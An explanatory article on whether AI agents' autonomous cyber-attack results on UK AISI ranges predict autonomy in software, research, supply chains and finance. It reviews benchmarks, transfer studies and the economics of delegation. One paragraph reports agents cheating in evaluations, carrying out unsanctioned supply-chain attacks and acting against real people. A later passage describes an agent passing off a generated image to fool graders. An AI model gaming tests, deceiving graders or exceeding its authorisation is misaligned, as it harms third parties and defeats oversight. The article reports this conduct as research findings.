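# Autonomous AI beyond cybersecurity: predicted spillover into software development, scientific research, supply chains and financial operations

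## The prediction and the cyber tests behind it

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool and reads the result, until it judges the task done. An agent operates autonomously when it carries out a task of many steps from start to finish without a person approving the steps along the way. Some of the most closely watched measurements of this autonomy come from computer security, because testers can put an agent in a simulated network (a cyber range) and measure how far it gets.

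The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model, made by the US developer Anthropic, was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help.

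Gerald Mako, a research affiliate of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum at the University of Cambridge, saw something much wider in that result. In an article for The Conversation, which Asia Times republished, he predicted that the same capability could soon let AI manage software development, scientific research, supply chains or financial operations on its own. He wrote of a shift from "powerful assistant to genuinely autonomous operator", with implications across many industries. Spillover is a convenient word for what he had in mind: the use in one kind of work of an ability that a model first showed in another. (Economists use the word for something else, an uncompensated effect on third parties.)

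The forecast consists of three claims: the ability Mythos Preview used in a network attack is general enough to also work for a drug screen or a month-end close of the accounts, firms will soon use it to run other work, and many industries will feel the effects. One of these claims could be true while another is false. A general ability might go unused for years because checking its output takes too much time or money, or firms might hand over a great deal of work in one industry and very little elsewhere. A cyber test doesn't directly support or refute any of the three claims. It shows what one model did on one simulated network, which is the forecast's starting point.

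### What happens inside an agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a billing program gives wrong totals. The software around the model, called a scaffold, sends the model the goal, a list of the tools it may use and an initially empty record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a few lines of reasoning and a request to open the file that calculates the totals. The scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the record and sends the whole record back. In its next reply, the model identifies a discount that the program subtracts twice and requests an edit, which the scaffold makes. The model then requests a test, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the record. If the total is right, the model writes that it has finished. If the total is still wrong, the cycle repeats.

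That loop is not specific to billing or hacking, which is a good part of why the forecast seems intuitively plausible. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent in AISI's original range tests as a standard "ReAct" agent (the name joins reasoning and acting) with access to a kit of security tools. With different tools and a different goal, the same scaffold can be used in a laboratory or an accounts department. Whether the model inside it is any good at laboratory work or accounting is a separate question.

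Testers measure the length of a run in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the range tests condensed older parts of the record during the run. The tests also limited the total number of tokens. A run therefore ends when the model finishes, gives up, or reaches the limit, and a model that fails by reaching the limit might have succeeded with a higher one.

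### Able, trusted, deployed

Mako's wording does not distinguish between a model being able to do a task, being trusted with it and being deployed to do it. A model is *able* to do a task if it sometimes completes it under test conditions. Someone who would bear the loss from a failure *trusts* the model with the task if they expect it to do the task reliably and do nothing else. An organisation has *deployed* it when the model is doing the work on real systems with real permissions.

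Mythos Preview was capable but not generally available. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to selected companies and infrastructure providers through a programme named Project Glasswing, while large British and American banks prepared to try the model in isolated environments. Yet The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on AISI's early tests, was already available in ChatGPT and to outside developers. Access to the two models differed because the companies made different decisions about release.

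More capable agents have not always been more trustworthy. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains (the outside code on which programs depend) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI also disclosed that, in one of its own routine cyber tests, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An employer would view these findings very differently from a success rate, but most benchmarks count an agent as able even if it finishes the job by doing something nobody asked for.

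### What AISI measured in April

AISI ran two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a "capture the flag" challenge, the tester hides a piece of text in a target system and the model scores by retrieving it. Each challenge tests one particular skill. AISI sorts the challenges into four levels of difficulty. The top level, "expert", corresponds to more than ten years of experience in the field, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

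The second digit of that number deserves little weight. AISI tested GPT-5.5 a few weeks later, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-task scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The two leading models were therefore roughly level on isolated skills and well ahead of the older GPT-5.4.

AISI built its ranges to test whether a model could string many steps together, since an attack takes more than isolated skills. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones, and the score is how far along the chain the agent gets. With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from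 Anthropic, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview's average combines three completed runs with seven that stopped much earlier. If a completed run counts for all 32 steps, the three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps the model took in total, and the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each. That is only a little further than Opus 4.6 usually got. The change in April was that some runs got past the hard part and then finished.

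The steps also differ in length. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best single run reached step 22, more than two thirds of the way through the chain. Because the later steps take longer, the paper estimates that this run covered only about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole chain. AISI's April post estimates 20 hours for the whole chain instead of 14.

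The same paper's results on newer models and larger token budgets may matter more for the pace of events. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For a given model, progress grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, and the testers saw no plateau. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special knowledge from the person running the agent. A 100-million-token run is also inexpensive, at about $85 for Opus 4.6 according to AISI's July post.

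AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The tests did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off an alarm. Testers gave the model network access at the start of every run and explicitly directed it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

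The lack of a penalty for clumsy actions seems the most serious of these gaps for the wider forecast. On the range, a clumsy action only uses up tokens, so an agent can try twenty things and keep the one that works. Sending twenty payments to find out which is correct would cause real problems.

### The May results and the time horizon

AISI's April post was out of date within weeks. Anthropic gave the institute a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, and AISI published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. (In April the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office-IT section of Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack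 industrial equipment.) GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, up from the 2 of 10 AISI first reported. With only ten runs, a move from 2 to 3 means very little, but solving a range that no model had solved before is a clearer threshold.

The May post also reports a trend in time horizons, a measure now common in research on AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, testers assign each task the time an expert would take, run the model on all the tasks, and find the task length at which its success rate falls to the chosen level. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set of isolated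 challenges. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's, and the estimate does not apply to every kind of job that takes a person 16 minutes.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months, so modest changes in *d* make a considerable difference. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would multiply the horizon by a little under 3 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate, counting from late 2024, was 4.7 months, which would multiply it by nearly 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above the faster curve. AISI did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend, and it warned against treating the curve as a prediction.

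The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is dropped, so the trend does not depend on a single release. The task set is the weaker part of the evidence. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the whole set and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, even under a deliberately tight token limit, so the tests can't measure how much longer a task it could handle. As outside support, AISI used data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, close to its own figure for cyber. However, software and security are closely related, so the agreement is weak evidence about more distant fields such as moving freight.

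### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported on a much harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a route in for the agent to find. AISI spent five months on the range, and a model solved it on first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

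Consistency sets this result apart from the spring's. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" reported in headlines was the time of the fastest run.

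AISI also saw behaviour that it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This is the cyber evidence closest to Mako's broader claim, because the description would fit a research assistant almost as well as a hacker. However, the models did this research inside a computer, where experiments take seconds and return results as text.

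The results have substantial caveats. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get from the models. The individual machines had automated defence software, known as endpoint protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations depend on cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials.

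Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He did think it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his comment that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI regards its figures as a lower bound, since better scaffolds or larger budgets could raise them.

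Some tests are harder than Zero Energy, at least in the sense that models still fail them. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### Where the article outruns its source

Mako's account of the April test correctly reports three complete runs out of ten and the estimate of 20 human hours. But it differs from AISI's report in two places, and both differences make the result look more conclusive than it was.

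The article calls The Last Ones a "final hurdle" that AI systems must clear before anyone considers them able to automate complex real-world attacks from end to end. The range's name probably contributed to that description. AISI introduced it as "a first step towards measuring this", and said in the same post that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI was right, and within eight months it had built a harder range that models had also beaten.

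The more important departure is Mako's statement that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers) in every major operating system and popular web browser "in the controlled test". AISI's post contains no such finding. Anthropic made the claim about its own model, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* attributes it to the company and treats AISI's evaluation as a separate event. Merging the two makes a developer's claim look like a government laboratory's finding. It also makes a test on a small simulated network look like a search of the world's most heavily used software, so the predicted spillover into supply chains and finance seems closer to what was tested than it is.

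Anthropic's claim may still be true. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It began by separating two hacking skills, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of a known flaw.

Epoch found a real jump in exploit performance. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, so that it could compare models that had not all been run on the same tests, and measured each model against the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Sceptics had argued that the two models were level. Epoch explained that some of the early comparisons used the weaker, earlier version of Mythos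 Preview, and that scores on several of the tests were too close to the maximum to show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws, which is what the "thousands" refers to, was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may partly reflect spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. A test on curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, was closer to a controlled comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier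 tools.

Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws were severe. It attributed part of this to the model's skill with exploits. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so the model can check a suspected flaw before reporting it to a human, a kind of built-in check that few occupations have.

AISI's ranges and Epoch's index can't show whether a run succeeded because of security skill or the capacity to sustain a long plan, so they can't establish how general the ability is. In AISI's July tests of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record which of the two GLM-5.2 lacked, and it wrote of the July results that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". Mako's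 prediction is plausible if Mythos Preview got through in April because it had become better at sustaining long plans. If it got through because it had become better at writing exploits, where Epoch measured the clearest gain, the result implies very little about how it would perform in a warehouse.

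## Whether skill at cyber tasks carries over to other work

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted-access programme, describes Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

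If training in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work produced the hacking skill, it may have produced other skills too. The word "spillover" is then slightly misleading, because the network attack would be a sign of general progress rather than its source. The effects on supply chains and finance would depend on whether the same training also improves planning and bookkeeping.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the gains were broad. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model is substantially more capable than the company's earlier models in software engineering, reasoning, computer use, knowledge work and research assistance. Anthropic also keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #3* that scores on that index followed a remarkably clear trend line until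 Mythos Preview broke above it. He wasn't surprised, because the model is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and a larger model should do better at many things, including security.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have to take Anthropic's explanation partly on trust. The data also included a large crawl of the public internet, where people publish a lot about vulnerabilities and exploits. A model can learn about security from this material even if nobody trains it on security exercises.

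Evidence also suggests that a developer can adjust cyber skill separately. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 the week after it announced Project Glasswing. In the release announcement, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company said it had experimented during training with "differentially reduc[ing]" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning lowering them without lowering other abilities. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the new model about equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and better in general capability. Accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

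Office skills can apparently improve a lot while hacking skill stays the same, which is a problem for anyone who uses cyber scores to gauge other skills. However, Anthropic didn't say how well its experiments worked, and holding a skill down may be much easier than building it separately. Evidence that developers deliberately train cyber skill upwards is harder to interpret. OpenAI has a cyber version of GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI included in its cyber index, but that version could differ from the standard one mainly in what it refuses to do.

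### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that score well on one kind of benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared published scores on about fifteen benchmarks. For each pair, it measured how closely the two rankings of models agreed, on a scale from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test.

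The 0.68 supports Mako less strongly than it appears to, because it mostly describes relationships between similar kinds of work. The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and mathematics is much closer to coding than either is to booking freight.

Release dates inflate the figure as well. Imagine that developers improve models at chess and at spelling every year through entirely separate work. If someone ranks six models, one from each of six years, the order will be the same on both tests and the correlation will be perfect. If all six models come from the same month, the correlation may vanish. As a formula, suppose each score is the sum of a steady trend over time and independent noise. The ordinary correlation between two tests is then

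T / (T + N),

where T is the variance that the trend contributes and N is the variance of the noise, both taken to be equal on the two tests. If T is nine times N, the correlation is 0.9. If they are equal, it is 0.5. The formula has no term for shared ability, yet it can produce correlations as high as Epoch's.

Epoch acknowledges the problem. METR's time-horizon scores cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those on other benchmarks.

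Principal component analysis represents each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The first component is the direction along which the points spread out most. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores, and the component's share of the total variance indicates how much of the difference between models a single number could capture. The second component is the direction, at right angles to the first, that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. If there were only two tests and they always agreed, all the points would lie on a line and the first component would account for 100% of the variance.

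Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind its index, which draws on 39 benchmarks. The first component explains about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well across the benchmarks. Many models had no scores on many of the tests, and Epoch filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar cases, which may make the data look more consistent than they are.

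The second component is only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce, but it bears more directly on the forecast. It gives large positive weights to The Agent Company (a simulated workplace), OSWorld and OSUniverse (tasks on a desktop computer), and a test built on the factory-building game Factorio. It gives large negative weights to vision tests and the hardest mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this component and OpenAI models, including GPT-5, scored lowest, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". The component suggests that skill at long tasks with tools, which an agent needs on a cyber range, is partly separate from skill at interpreting images or doing advanced mathematics.

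### Deep and contingent ability

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each needs its own work. They rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers work on each one.

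Skill at one task has carried over to others in some AI systems but not in all. The program AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained to predict the next word of web text, came to outperform specialised systems on many language tasks.

If ability is deep, a model that can plan a 32-step attack should need little extra training to become useful in finance or a laboratory, and progress should reach both at about the same time. If ability is contingent, each field needs its own investment. The order of progress would then depend on who buys training data and builds practice environments, and progress could take a long time to reach a small but important occupation. It might still be broad and fast, but only while the investment continued.

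Benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether skill carries over between fields or developers train models for each field separately. Epoch counts the second component of the scores as slight evidence for separate training, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models turned out unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training environments for particular industries might be stronger evidence, although developers could also be buying them because training in one industry carries over well to others. A cleaner test would use an unusual benchmark that no model had been trained for, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual.

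Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 offer conflicting evidence on this question. Mythos Preview became skilled at exploits without security training, which fits the deep reading, though writing an exploit is a kind of programming, so the skill carried over only to a closely related task. Opus 4.7 fits the contingent reading better, because its office skills improved while its cyber skill did not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the lead in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The model, which OpenAI offers for office work, is also the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. This doesn't help much to decide whether skills carry over between fields, because a company that had trained hard for each field separately could make the same announcement. Partial transfer seems most likely, with skills carrying over easily between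 neighbouring kinds of work and much less reliably between distant ones.

### Whether the common factor is weakening

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the first component over time. Psychologists find a similar component in human test scores, called *g* for general intelligence, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 language models. Krakauer cautions that such a component is a statistical regularity. It might reflect one shared mechanism, but could equally reflect training on the same internet text or later models being better.

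Krakauer compared models on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. He suggests that depth of search and breadth of recall were becoming separate strengths.

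He also warns that with only four models the second factor "cannot be confirmed statistically". The 64% is even less informative than his warning implies, because by a rough calculation, four unrelated tests taken by four models would produce a first component of about 60% by chance. The figure therefore can't distinguish a weakened common factor from no common factor.

Test ceilings also make the decline in correlations harder to interpret. Once the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, most of the remaining difference between them is noise, and independent noise does not correlate across benchmarks. The decline is a good reason to be careful about applying correlations from 2023 to current models, but it doesn't show that general ability has split into separate skills.

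Some newer indexes give models several scores instead of one. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separately estimates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. It estimates that models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and that the best models reached a "skilled generalist" level on agentic work around the summer of 2026. Human experts still led on fluid intelligence. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model settled on a different solution, which shifts the estimated dates by a few months to a few years.

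Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate scores for fields such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can show where a model is unusually strong or weak. For example, if a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index, it does better at mathematics than its results elsewhere would suggest. But Epoch rescales each field to match the general index, so the scores can't show whether cyber skill is advancing faster than other skills. Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months over the cyber trend also doesn't imply the same lead in any other field.

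### Training on one task and testing on another

A more direct approach is to train a model on one kind of task and measure how its performance on others changes. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. They weighted each attempt by its score minus the average score of all attempts at that task, divided by the standard deviation of those scores.

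The researchers trained the model for 150 steps in one of four text-based environments and then tested it in the other three. They averaged results over the last four saved versions of the model and repeated every experiment three times.

| Training environment | What the agent does | Information to process | Planning complexity | Performance in the other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes a box to a target on a grid without getting stuck | High | High | High |
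| SciWorld | Carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory | Medium | High | High |
| WebShop | Finds the right item in an online shop | High | Low | Medium |
| ALFWorld | Does household tasks across several rooms | Low | Medium | Low |

Surface resemblance between tasks mattered less than one might expect. ALFWorld and SciWorld both require an agent to find and handle objects, yet training on the abstract box puzzle prepared the model better for SciWorld's laboratory tasks than training on ALFWorld's household tasks did. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much information an agent must process at each step and how hard it is to plan a long sequence of actions.

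Four environments are very few for identifying two causes. The researchers therefore varied one of the causes directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the model sees during training, without changing the task. Performance in the other environments consistently improved. This is better evidence than the comparison in the table, at least for the role of information.

In the preliminary experiments, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environment rose, so much of the paper concerns how to limit that loss. Step-by-step reasoning during training helped preserve performance elsewhere. A preparatory round of training on worked examples protected performance in the fields the examples covered, but performance dropped significantly in other fields.

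SciWorld was especially difficult. The model's success rate there stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, and the researchers had to supply expert demonstrations before they could use SciWorld in the study. This fits the contingent reading fairly well, since the model gained the missing skill only after it was given demonstrations.

A simulated company network has both of the properties that helped, because an agent must sort through a lot of information and plan many dependent steps. Practice on such networks might carry over to other work better than the subject matter would suggest, but the study didn't include one. The study also used an eight-billion-parameter model in four text simulations, which is very different from Mythos Preview, and a larger model may keep more of its other skills.

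### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) used nine existing benchmarks to compare time horizons between fields at a 50% success rate. For software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

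The absolute levels are now out of date, but the gap between fields is still informative. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would need nearly two years to reach the level software had already reached. Inaccurate clicking caused part of the gap. In 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper, the agent had clicked in the wrong place. A model that plans well can still fail at office work because of such errors, though they might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents could read a web page's underlying structure.

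METR also borrowed an assumption from software. In its model, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. Where METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed a β of about 0.6, the average on its software tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Length may not matter that much in other fields. For video understanding it hardly mattered, and METR declined to calculate a horizon.

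### Paid work beyond software

Task length was also a poor guide to agents' performance on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents projects that human freelancers have already been paid to complete. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. They include some software, but also architecture, product design, audio and animation. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn in 3D with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company, with only a recorded voiceover to start from.

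Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's version. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, another Anthropic model.

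Better models account for only part of the increase. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. The usual budget was $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. Even so, the Center for AI Safety displayed three Fable 5 projects and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

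Scores on cyber and freelance tasks both roughly doubled between these generations of Anthropic models. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attack scenarios, Epoch AI lists 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5, which belongs to the same generation as Fable 5. General improvement could explain both gains, but so could separate training for each kind of work. The newer scores also come from differently named models, Mythos 5 for cyber tasks and Fable 5 for freelance work.

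The freelance projects took professionals about 25 hours on average, close to AISI's estimate of 20 hours for its first corporate range, although a few very long projects may pull the average up. Within the index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current agents take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon measured on software or security tasks therefore can't be used to predict how an agent will do on an animation or a floor plan that takes a person equally long.

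Scores can differ greatly between human and automated grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results for older models matched the human ones. On newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

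One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can be misled. The agent used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it with a malformed 3D model. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right application and inspect it. The Center for AI Safety considers this kind of computer use the weakest skill of current agents, so the gap that METR measured in 2025 has not disappeared.

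GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. Scores from this grader are therefore better evidence of which of two models is ahead than of how much professional work either could do.

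Even with perfect grading, these tests would not measure everything Mako's forecast covers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean an agent could do a whole job. For each freelance project in the index, someone has already decided what the client needs, collected the files and written the brief. An agent running a company's operations would have to do much of that work itself.

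## What decides which work is handed to agents first

When a firm hands a person's task to an agent, it pays for the agent, for checking its work and for the mistakes the check misses. These costs can outweigh a large difference in ability.

Suppose a person does a task at cost *w*. An agent does it at cost *c*, and someone checks the result at cost *k*. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the check catches the failure with probability *d*, and a person redoes the task at cost *w*. A failure that nobody catches causes a loss *L*. On average, delegation pays when

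c + k + (1 − p)[d·w + (1 − d)·L] < w.

The table applies this to two invented cases, a change to a company's software and the release of a payment to a supplier.

| | Code change | Payment release |
|---|---|---|
| Person's cost (*w*) | $400 | $40 |
| Agent's cost (*c*) | $10 | $2 |
| Cost of checking (*k*) | $60 | $15 |
| Agent's success rate (*p*) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Share of failures caught (*d*) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
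| Loss from an uncaught failure (*L*) | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost with an agent | $182 | about $118 |

The firm should delegate the code change, which then costs less than half as much, and keep the clerk for payments. Delegating the code change is the better choice even though the coding agent fails four times as often as the payment agent, because its errors are cheap to catch. Delegating a payment costs $118, of which $100 is the expected loss from wrong payments that nobody notices. It would cost less than using the clerk if the same $15 check caught about 92% of the errors, or if the agent succeeded about 99% of the time.

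Checking also determines whether delegating the code change is cheaper. Without it, the change would cost $10 plus a one-in-five chance of losing $2,000, for an expected cost of $410, slightly more than paying the programmer.

The comparison is a little unfair to agents because it assumes people never make mistakes. If the clerk also sends a wrong payment about 1.6% of the time, the two options cost the same. A firm that doesn't know its clerks' error rate can't tell which option costs less.

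OpenAI's benchmark paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula. It adds up the model's cost, the cost of an expert's review and, whenever the model's work loses to a human expert's, the full cost of doing the task by hand. On the benchmark's 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, worth $361, and a review took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts and won 39% of comparisons with their work. After review and rework were included, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than experts working alone. Letting the expert ask for repeated attempts raised these figures to 1.39 and 1.63. With the older GPT-4o, a single attempt followed by rework was slower than working without AI.

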